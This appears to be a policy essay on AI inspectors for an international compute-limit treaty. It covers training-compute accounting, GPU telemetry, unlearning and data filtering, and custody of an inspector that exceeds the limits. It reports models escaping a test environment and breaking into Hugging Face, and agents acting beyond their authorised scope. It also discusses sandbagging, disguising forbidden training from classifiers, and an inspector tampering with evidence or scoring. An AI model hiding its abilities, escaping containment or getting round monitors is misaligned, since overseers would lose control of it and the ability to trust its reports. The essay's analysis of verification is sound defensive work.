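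### Models that a count would misjudge

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released less than six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. GPT-5 was generally the more capable model, so if the estimate is right, an inspector that ranked them by training compute would have put the two in the wrong order.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text in pre-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Scaling laws for predicting text don't cover this training, because a model can become much better at a task without becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

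Reinforcement learning on a single skill can also take very little compute. Suppose B's 500-billion-parameter model makes 10,000 attempts to break into a copy of the test network and writes 50,000 tokens in each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. The total is 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.004% of the original training run. Those attempts might be enough to take the model over the limit, and the extra operations would be far too few to detect through compute accounting.

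The record would still help the inspector if it read the training code instead of just counting operations. The inspector would easily recognise 10,000 attempts on a copy of the test network unless B had disguised them.

Some of a model's ability comes not from training but from its harness, the software around it that gives it tasks, tools and a working memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model was the same both times, so no calculation from its training record could have predicted both scores. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies because that harness is the same for every developer's model.

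A much smaller improvement could put B's model over the limit. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, its chance of at least one break-in over a hundred attempts is 39%. If a better harness raises the rate to 1%, the chance is 63%. B could build that harness after the inspection without training the model further. The states could require B to submit the harness it plans to use, but if B sells access to the model, its customers will build their own. The agreement would have to leave a margin for later improvements to the harness, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

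Given these cases, the inspector shouldn't clear a model because of a forecast, but it can use one to decide where to investigate. Suppose earlier models with a similar record broke into the network in about 5% of attempts, and B's new model fails 430 times in a row. Either B has removed the skill or the model is hiding it. The inspector could fine-tune a copy of the model to try to bring the skill out. It shouldn't accuse B on the forecast alone. For much the same reason, the investigators in the sandbagging game wrongly suspected a small model that had been padded to look large.

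### Recognising a change that matters

Suppose B has changed 40 lines of its training code since its last approved model. The inspector can see that the new lines adjust how strongly the model learns from certain mistakes, but the inspector has never seen this method before. B describes it as a fix for unstable training runs. The change could stabilize training, triple its efficiency, or do both.

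METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on judging that no such change was critical. METR's staff follow the field closely and could ask OpenAI questions. An inspector 16 months behind may have no information about the research that led to the 40 lines. It could correctly explain what each line does without being able to tell how much it matters. Scher and Thiergart consider algorithmic progress a core difficulty of verification.

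The inspector can instead try to measure the effect by training two small models that differ only in the 40 lines, then comparing their loss and their scores on simple hacking exercises. At 40% of capacity, 200 of B's chips could do about 4.8 × 10²² operations in a week, roughly a thousandth of the full run. That would be enough to train two models, each using half of those operations. The inspector can make this comparison with little understanding of the method.

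Small runs can mislead, though, because some methods work better on larger models. Suppose B's change multiplies training efficiency by a factor that grows by half with each tenfold increase in operations. If the factor is 1.1 at a thousandth of the full size, it will be 3.7 at full size. At a ten-thousandth, it would be about 0.73, making training 27% less efficient, so an inspector that tested only that size would dismiss the change. By testing several sizes, the inspector could see the factor growing and extrapolate, although the trend might not continue.

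Small runs are least useful for judging reinforcement learning methods. This kind of training reinforces a model's successful attempts, so a method that greatly improves hacking in B's full model might do nothing for a small model that never succeeds. The inspector could instead apply the old and new methods to copies of the full model, but this takes much more computing power, and the copies might gain the skill that the agreement forbids.

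If B had made 30 changes, testing each one separately would require 30 pairs of runs. The inspector could start by comparing the whole new code with the last approved version, and test individual changes only if the results differed. The results would often differ, since most changes to training code are meant to improve something. The states would have to decide how large an improvement B may make without having to explain its source.

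A weaker inspector can often find out whether an unfamiliar change matters if it has enough computing power and the effect appears in small models. If the effect appears only at full size, the inspector would have to recognise the idea from the code alone, which requires ability. A sensible rule would be to treat any change the inspector can't explain or measure as possibly important, and require more tests of the finished model. This rule would burden B most when its researchers had discovered something new.

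### Checking the record against the machines

The inspector can also compare B's account with telemetry, which is measurements from the running chips and their power supplies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that frontier-scale training could be recognisable from the number of chips involved, their steady use near full speed and the pattern of communication between them. These signs don't show what the model is learning, so the inspector can read them without understanding the model.

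Hausenloy and Li gave this job to Claude in the demonstration that Cankaya mentions. Claude had to tell training from running a model and also judge how large the model was. It could use the machine's activity, clock speeds and temperature as well as its power and memory readings. It also gave its confidence and the signals behind its verdict, so a person or a simple program could check, for example, whether the power had stayed constant. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures.

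*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a classifier that uses only power readings and was fitted to recordings of Llama models in training. It recognised training runs of Qwen models, which were not in those recordings, and distinguished them from finished models in use and from the training of an image-recognition network. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, was a borderline case. A classifier like this can evidently recognise the training of a new model of a familiar type, but B could be using a design that looks as unusual as BERT did, or more so.

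B could also disguise its training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could keep modifying a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it, even if this made the work less efficient. B might accept doubling the cost of a training run to keep it secret. The paper suggests that a language model running on site could review system logs and usage statistics for signs of disguise.

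Telemetry is also useless if B can falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore considers setting tasks for chips when neither the chips nor the computers that control them can be trusted. Some tasks have steps that must be done in order, some fill the chip's memory, and others require large matrix multiplications. A chip that was secretly doing other work might respond late. The inspector would need only a clock and the expected times, which A and B could measure in advance on identical chips.

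Cankaya argues that totals such as the number of training operations, or the share of computing spent on training, provide too little information to detect secret development. The share spent on training can mislead in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the process generating attempts, which looks like the ordinary running of a finished model. If B used 900 chips to generate attempts at hacking and 100 to learn from them, the inspector could classify every chip correctly and still report that 90% of them were only running a model.

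Cankaya considers it an open question whether better AI would make these classifiers more reliable. A stronger inspector might notice subtler signs in the readings, but B could use a stronger model to design the disguise. The states can limit that advantage by collecting readings that are hard to fake, such as the total power entering the building, and checking that the declared work accounts for all of it.

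## Whether an inspector can recognize hazards it was made ignorant of

An inspector can find a disguised attack in B's training record only if it can tell an attack from maintenance code. A restricted inspector, whose makers removed or withheld dangerous knowledge to prevent misuse, may lack that ability.

The inspector recognises the hazard in the 4,000-line script that B calls a backup tool if it correctly labels the script an attack. It explains the hazard if it can point to the lines that matter and say what an intruder could do with them. It produces the hazard if it can write a working attack itself. People can often recognise a hazard they couldn't produce. An airport screener can spot a weapon on an X-ray without being able to build one, and A and B want an inspector like that. But the screener trained on many pictures of weapons, while a restricted inspector may never have seen an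 attack.

### What each restriction leaves in the model

An inspector that releases only a two-phrase verdict can't give anyone an attack, however much dangerous knowledge it contains. The main reason to limit that knowledge is that B will hold the inspector's weights, and if the model is open-weight, so can everyone else. Access to the weights makes two common safeguards nearly useless. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves its knowledge in place, and developers can undo the training by fine-tuning on a handful of examples. An output classifier is a separate program that blocks dangerous answers, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

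Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that further training can often recover the information and that much of it may remain in the weights. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), compressing the model to four bits per weight also makes existing methods fail. The states might compress the inspector this way to fit it into a small sealed machine. They could then certify the full-size model as harmless but install a compressed copy that had regained the knowledge.

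Unlearning can also remove too much. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. In up to 98.7% of their test cases, the unlearned model gave an irrelevant or nonsensical answer. They were searching for failures, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary use. But standard benchmarks had missed these gaps, and the states' tests could miss them too. An inspector that had lost its knowledge of hacking might also have lost its knowledge of how an ordinary backup works, and would then flag harmless scripts.

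Most unlearning methods need a complete list of what to forget. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead proposes listing the tasks the model should keep and making it forget everything else. A and B would then not have to list every hazard, but the inspector would have even less general knowledge to apply to something new.

The last method is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censors, points out that the model then can't produce the information unless someone later teaches it to the model or supplies it in a prompt. Filtering is therefore the restriction most likely to keep working when B has the weights, but it is also the most likely to leave the inspector unable to recognise an attack.

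### Training a model without the dangerous text

The most detailed public test of filtering concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for listed keywords and approved more than 90% of documents without further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, reviewed the flagged documents from the data for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

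O'Brien and colleagues used public questions, a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, to measure what the models had learned. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent overall loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

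The ignorance was fairly durable. The filtered models still resisted relearning the filtered material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and think an attacker's main obstacle may be collecting good data. The data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, which might deter a criminal but not state B.

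Other evidence suggests that a model can much more quickly regain some of what filtering removes. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text learned to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens of it, roughly the length of a novel. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on only about 21 billion tokens, and a model can probably pick up a field's vocabulary faster than its facts.

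The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* most useful for an inspector put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, so they could still use facts they had lost. However, each abstract contained the answer, and the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read it. An inspector would first have to notice that it needed to look a script up.

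Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Hacking relies on the same programming skills as ordinary software work, so a filter strict enough to remove it could leave the inspector poor at reading any code.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers might also remove text about how researchers test and monitor AI, to make models worse at scheming. A model trained that way might be safer, but as an inspector it would know less about sandbagging. B could exploit this by arguing, on plausible safety grounds, for removing the knowledge that would expose B's methods.

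### Recognising harm without being able to produce it

The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions and never had to identify a hazard, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to follow instructions. A and B need a test of how well a model recognises hazards after filtering has removed its knowledge of them, and nobody appears to have published one. Part of this test would be easy to run, because the filtered and unfiltered models are public. Researchers could train both to label documents as hazardous or harmless and compare their mistakes.

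The closest published work removes the ability to produce harm but not the knowledge behind it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights a model relies on to write harmful answers. They set at most about one weight in 100,000 to zero, sparing those important for ordinary tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' average harmfulness fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in a small Llama model and from 0.17 to almost zero in a Qwen model.

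They then asked the altered models whether various requests were harmful. They also tested models after removing the weights responsible for refusing, using a lighter and a heavier method.

| Weights removed | Llama: harmful requests flagged | Llama: harmless requests flagged | Qwen: harmful requests flagged | Qwen: harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Those for producing harmful answers | 100% | 32% | 90% | 8% |
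| Those for refusing, lighter method | 99% | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| Those for refusing, heavier method | 99% | 63% | 18% | 12% |

The second row shows that a model can largely keep its ability to recognize hazards after losing the ability to produce them. Both models could also still explain the hazards, though the quality of their explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. But false alarms rose sharply in Llama, and the altered Qwen refused to answer 91% of the recognition questions. For the first two rows, the researchers avoided refusals by supplying the opening words of the answer, and A and B's software could do the same.

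These results don't show that an ignorant model can recognise hazards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to produce them, so it still had the knowledge, and B could restore that ability the same way. The task was also easier than an inspection, because the purpose of a harmful request is usually explicit, while B would hide the purpose of its script.

Research on offensive language offers more direct but less encouraging evidence on the effects of filtering. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the training data made a model worse at both identifying and producing toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, helped a model form an internal concept of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress later.

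O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this second effect applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness, and not to precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. That supports filtering as a way to prevent a model from producing hazardous content, but it suggests that filtering would also make such content harder for the model to recognize. A model can learn what an insult looks like from millions of ordinary conversations, but the filtered documents may be its only source for a specialised attack technique.

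### The Hugging Face investigation

Safeguards can also stop an inspector from analysing an attack it knows enough to recognise. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible, and had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

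Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside its network. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours instead of days. Its first account didn't name the models that had failed, but a later one identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

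On this account, safeguards were the obstacle, and there is no sign that the American models lacked the knowledge. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users wider access. A provider can lift a safeguard for a particular user, but it can't quickly add knowledge that the model never learned.

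The case also offers some encouragement about the capability gap, because GLM-5.2 apparently helped reconstruct the work of somewhat stronger models. The attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, while CNA describes GLM-5.2 as nearly rivalling the leading American models at coding. But Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in, whereas an inspector has to work out whether there is anything to find. Hugging Face also had the attacker's full log and help from outside specialists, and its account gives no error rate for GLM-5.2.

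A and B should therefore test their inspector on real attack code during certification, and count a refusal as a failed inspection. If the software recorded refused files as clean, the inspector would miss every violation in the files that mattered most. B could plant alarming but harmless text beside a violation to make the inspector refuse to read it. Removing the inspector's refusals would prevent this, but the states would have to test it again afterwards. The heavier method in the table left Qwen recognising only 18% of harmful requests. Qwen also gave absurd explanations, such as attributing the harm in a request for a hacking script to spelling mistakes.

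### Matching against a protected list

If the inspector doesn't know what attacks look like, A and B can give it a list of known attack code. A program could then compare B's files with the list, which requires no knowledge from the inspector. Companies that make DNA to order similarly compare orders with known dangerous sequences and send close matches to a specialist.

The list would itself be dangerous, so the states could store a fingerprint of each passage instead of the passage. This protects the contents, but changing one character of a passage changes its whole fingerprint, so a small edit prevents a match. If the list holds a fingerprint of every run of five lines in a known attack, B can defeat it by making a trivial change to every fifth line, because every run of five then contains a changed line.

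A looser list catches more variations but also flags more harmless files. In *Deep Ignorance*, keywords alone flagged 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training, and a classifier then labeled almost half of those harmless. Neither kind of list helps much with a technique that nobody has listed. Chemical weapons inspectors have faced the same problem with agents missing from the treaty's schedules.

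### Narrow classifiers

A classifier trained on examples can recognise variations that an exact list misses. Experts with security clearance could label thousands of attacks and harmless scripts, and the states could train a small model to tell them apart. The model would output only a score, so it couldn't write an attack. The states would still have to keep its weights secret from B, which could otherwise use them to revise an attack until the score fell.

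The classifier's accuracy depends on how closely B's attacks resemble the experts' examples. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks that use familiar techniques and 20% of those that use new ones. If 90% of attacks are familiar, it catches 87.5% overall. But B chooses its own technique, and if B always chooses a new one, the classifier catches only 20%.

The states can estimate that lower figure before they rely on the classifier. If the experts sort their examples into ten families of techniques, the states can train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have left out each family once. The estimate will still be somewhat optimistic, because B may invent an eleventh family.

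### Reference material

The open-book experiment suggests a more flexible remedy. A and B could keep the inspector ignorant but give it a technical library during each inspection. The software could search for the entries most similar to each file and add them to the prompt, so the inspector wouldn't have to know what to look up. Afterwards, the states would wipe the machine and lock the library away. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models, where only trusted users could connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge.

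For this to work, A and B would need a model that had never learned the dangerous material, not one trained to be unable to process it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes such material. Those models failed to answer even when given the abstract. That helps prevent misuse, but an inspector trained this way couldn't use the library either.

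The states could also fine-tune the inspector on the library just before an inspection. That might teach it more than a prompt can hold, but they would no longer be running the model they had certified.

A library should be more useful than a list against new attacks, because general principles can apply to techniques it doesn't describe. If an entry explains how intruders usually conceal a connection, a capable inspector might recognise an unfamiliar way of doing it. But the inspector would have to reason from the principle to the new case, and a weaker model is most likely to fail at that step.

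### Sending doubtful cases to specialists

Human specialists are the best of these substitutes for recognising unfamiliar hazards, because they can investigate a new technique by asking questions and running experiments. But they still recognise a known attack faster and more reliably than one that nobody has described. They would also remember what they read. The states could reduce that risk by showing them only the doubtful passage, in a sealed room, though it is harder to judge out of context.

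The number of referrals could also become unmanageable. If the inspector read 23,000 compliant records and wrongly flagged 32% of them, as the altered Llama model did with harmless requests, the specialists would receive 7,360. One person spending 15 minutes on each would need 46 working weeks to review them.

More seriously, the specialists see only what the inspector sends, and an inspector that finds nothing odd about a new attack won't send it. The inspector could also send a random sample of unflagged records, but that would help only if violations were common. Alternatively, it could refer everything it can't identify as harmless. It would then need to know what ordinary code looks like instead of what attacks look like, and restricting its knowledge of hazards doesn't have to remove that. B would respond by making its attack look as ordinary as possible.

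### What a restricted inspector can certify

A restricted inspector can still certify the results of checks that only compare or calculate, such as matching fingerprints and rerunning segments of training. It can also report break-ins on the test network, though people who know how to hack would have to supply the fine-tuning examples.

After reading B's data and code, the inspector can certify that it found nothing resembling the hazards in a particular edition of the list, library and classifier, but not that the material contains no attacks. The states can measure the inspector's sensitivity to those hazards. They should also permit a third verdict, "unresolved", for material that it can identify neither as hazardous nor as harmless. With only two verdicts, the inspector would have to either accuse B or clear it on evidence it didn't understand.

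The restriction may not be worthwhile. If B's own models are already at least as good at hacking, and the states can keep the inspector's weights from everyone else, A and B would do better to use an unrestricted inspector.

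## When the inspector nears the limits it enforces

An unrestricted inspector may itself exceed the limit it enforces. For example, the agreement would have banned the specialist in network attacks described earlier but allowed the model that the specialist examined.

The inspector's closeness to the limit matters only if no inspector within the limit could do the job. Let K be the limit, and let J be the lowest ability in the same field at which an inspector can tell systems above K from systems below it, with error rates that states A and B accept. If J is below K, the states can keep their inspector within their own rules. If J is above K, they have to exempt the inspector from the limit, find a measurement that takes less ability, or accept more errors. J depends on what counts as proof that a system has crossed the limit, and that differs between hacking, biology and AI research.

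### Hacking

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

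OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of them in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

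Scoring these attacks took almost no hacking ability, because it only meant checking whether the commands ran. Preparing the tests took skill and time, since somebody had to choose well-protected targets and establish that the flaws were new. OpenAI first said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, and it reached its conclusion 25 days later. A shared inspector with one week would need experts to prepare the targets in advance.

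It would also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but that rate doesn't measure whether it could have carried them out. The reported benchmark results came from a version with wider access than the default.

For hacking, J is therefore probably below K, at least for confirming a violation. Clearing a model is harder because failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, but a more capable inspector would have that problem too.

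### Biology

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

Nobody can score either threshold by letting the model make a weapon. For known weapons, experts can write an answer key, which an inspector that has never learned the subject could use inside the sealed machine. For a weapon that nobody has made, there is no answer key, so someone has to predict whether the model's design would work. Human experts may not be able to do this reliably for much longer. The Institute for Progress cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and clearly outperformed human virologists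 on questions about laboratory problems.

A laboratory could build and test a similar, harmless design, but this would take far longer than a week, and the results might not apply to the dangerous one. If A and B added a limit like CB-2 to their agreement, J could well be above K.

### AI research

The Institute for Progress divides AI research ability into software engineering and research taste, or judgment about which experiments are worth trying. Engineering is often as easy to score as hacking. For example, the inspector can check whether a model has made a training program faster by timing the program.

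Research taste is different because judging ideas is a large part of the ability. Suppose one in a hundred new training ideas works. A developer that tests them at random needs about 100 experiments for each success. If an inspector recognises 80% of the good ideas and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, about 14% of the ideas it approves will work. A developer that tests only those ideas needs about seven experiments for each success. An inspector that can tell A whether B's latest idea matters could therefore speed up the research of anyone who possessed the inspector.

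The test network, by contrast, can register a break-in without being able to attack anything. It can help train an attacker, but the attacker still has to supply the skill.

Trials on small models can sometimes replace judgement, but not for ideas that work only at full size. So in research, J may be at or above K.

### How close models are to restricted research ability

No government has agreed on a limit for AI systems' research ability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded by proposing thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, but left their values to be set by later analysis. Frontier AI companies' measurements are the best guide to how soon such a limit might apply to an inspector.

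On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

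The agents still depended on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people chose the research priorities. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so even a developer with full access to the work could score only part of it.

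In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and models tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. In another Anthropic project, described by the Institute for Progress, models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people are a small comparison group, and the project had a score to improve, which many research questions lack.

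Outside evidence is mixed. According to the institute, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

General models seem close to the restricted level of ability in engineering but further from it in choosing what to study. If A and B banned models that can run a research project without human direction, today's best models would probably be lawful inspectors. The states freeze an inspector once they have certified it, so one chosen now would probably stay lawful unless someone greatly improved the software around it. The models available to replace it in 2028 might exceed the limit.

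### What the MIRI draft would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that limits training by the number of operations. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Limiting operations also avoids most of the conflict between enforcing a limit and staying within it, because an inspector can count operations without having dangerous abilities itself.

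None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions an AI inspector, so whether one could exceed the limits depends on the general rules. The table applies those rules to possible inspectors.

| Possible inspector | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Existing model, unchanged | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |
| Existing model, retrained with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed for the training |
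| Existing model, retrained with 10²² to 10²³ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| Existing model, retrained with over 10²³ operations | Banned, and unclear whether an exemption could apply |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Banned without an exemption |

An existing model above the line could therefore serve as the inspector. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They don't try to stop people from running these models, partly because many have public weights, but they would prevent large modifications. The states could still adapt one considerably. For a dense model with 500 billion parameters, 10²² operations are enough for about 3.3 billion tokens of further training, and 10²³ are enough for about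 33 billion.

A new model above the line would need an exemption. The treaty's technical body could grant one for activities such as "safety evaluations", medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and the United States and China could each veto it. It is unclear whether "safety evaluations" would include training a new inspector or only the training involved in a test, such as fine-tuning a copy of a suspect model. The exemption clause also refers only to the 10²⁴ limit, so it may not cover heavy retraining of an existing model.

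The draft could reverse the capability gap. If the inspector is an old model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a new lawful model can be trained with at most a fiftieth as many. Training methods would have to become 50 times as efficient before lawful models caught up. That would take about 3.6 years if efficiency tripled each year, about 2.2 years if it grew sixfold each year, and less than a year at the 60-fold catch-up rate. The draft also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this progress if states obey the ban.

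That ban again requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar method would greatly increase a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this by restricting training runs above 10²² operations to a list of approved methods. An inspector then has to recognise the approved methods rather than assess new ones, which takes much less ability. However, developers can't use a harmless new method until experts have reviewed it, and a developer could still disguise a forbidden method as an approved one.

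Counting operations does little about dangerous skills that take few operations to teach. The 10,000 practice break-ins in the earlier example took 2 × 10²¹ operations, a fifth of the amount that requires approval. The articles also don't specify whether several small training runs on the same model count as one.

The draft treaty puts few restrictions on running models because, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't seem able to cause catastrophe or greatly speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do either, the rules must cover running them too. OpenAI's announcements suggest that this point is closer than it was when they wrote. A later version of the treaty might restrict the use of the strongest existing models, and an inspector built on one of them would then need an exemption.

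### Keeping the inspector below the limit

For a limit on hacking, the simplest choice is an inspector that complies with the limit itself. When A and B certify the inspector, they should run the break-in test on it with the best software they can build around it, because better tools could take it over the limit later.

The inspector will still miss disguised attacks in B's training data that a more able model would recognise. Removing the inspector's hazardous knowledge to keep it lawful would make it miss more. If the states can't accept the extra misses, they could divide the reading among several narrow models. One might look for unusual network connections, another for stolen passwords and a third for changes to the training code.

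The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues encourages narrow AI for specific applications, so a treaty like theirs might easily allow such inspectors. But several models that are each within the limit can exceed it when combined. Suppose one model finds flaws, another turns them into attacks and a third moves through the network afterwards. None can break in alone, so each passes the test, but together they might succeed in most attempts. A and B would have to apply the limit to all the inspectors as one system, including the software that connects them.

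Splitting the task between models also works badly for research taste. One model could estimate an idea's cost and another could check its mathematics, but something still has to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. A model that does this well has the restricted ability, even if it has little other knowledge.

### Exempting an inspector under joint custody

If J is above K, A and B could keep one model that exceeds the limit and allow neither state to use it alone. This would give them the most capable inspector, but losing its weights would be more dangerous than losing those of any lawful model.

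OpenAI's controls on Astra give some idea of what custody would involve. The company encrypts saved copies of the model and isolates the machines that run it. It also monitors everything the model does with tools, including the reasoning it writes, and alerts people who can stop it. OpenAI says new models must pass behavioural tests before employees can use them widely.

A and B couldn't copy the monitoring directly. The inspector's written reasoning would be full of B's secrets, so no one from A could read it. If B's staff monitored it instead, they might stop the inspector just as it found something. An automatic monitor inside the sealed machine would avoid both problems, but it would sometimes stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its own monitoring may do this, including to long-running agents. The states would have to treat a stopped inspection as unfinished, and B shouldn't be able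 to deploy its model until the inspector had finished.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. An inspector with hacking tools and access to B's computers could do the same, for example by attacking the test network's scoring software instead of running the test, or by altering evidence while examining it. Its output could also become harder to restrict. The states rely on the sealed machine to release only two phrases, but a model at OpenAI's Critical level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems such as this one. The states could reduce this danger by giving the exempt model copies of the files and no tools except search, but it could then no longer test B's model directly.

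The states also need to decide what happens if the agreement ends. Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to stop a withdrawing state from using its AI chips. Each side could have a switch that permanently disables the other's large clusters, chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working, or the states could put the equipment in a third country. A and B could use the approval method for the inspector, so that it stops unless both renew their approval each month. B could then prevent an inspection by refusing to renew, but it would not be able to deploy its own model.

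An exemption for "inspector training" above the limit would also let a developer disguise a forbidden run as an exempt one. Even a genuine inspector run would teach the developer's engineers how to train models above the limit. The safest exemption would cover a single training run that both states conduct together, with no general right to train inspectors. Building the inspector from an existing model would make even that run unnecessary.

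### Using a stronger model only for disputes

A less risky arrangement uses a lawful inspector for ordinary work and keeps the exempt model switched off until a case needs it. Suppose the ordinary inspector catches 60% of violations and flags 10% of compliant systems. The stronger model then reviews every flag, confirming 95% of the real violations and 2% of the false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, false accusations fall from 10% to 0.2% of compliant systems. But the pair catches only 57% of violations, because the stronger model never reviews the ones the first inspector missed.

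The states can catch more violations by having the ordinary inspector refer more cases to the stronger model. If it refers anything unusual, it might pass on 85% of violations and 40% of compliant systems. The pair would then catch about 81% of violations and wrongly accuse 0.8% of compliant developers. But in a year with 50 compliant systems, the stronger model would review 20 of them instead of five, giving its custodians more chances to make a mistake.

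A should also be able to demand a review when the ordinary inspector finds nothing. The challenge inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are a poor model because each one needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A and B could instead each have a fixed number of reviews a year that the other can't refuse.

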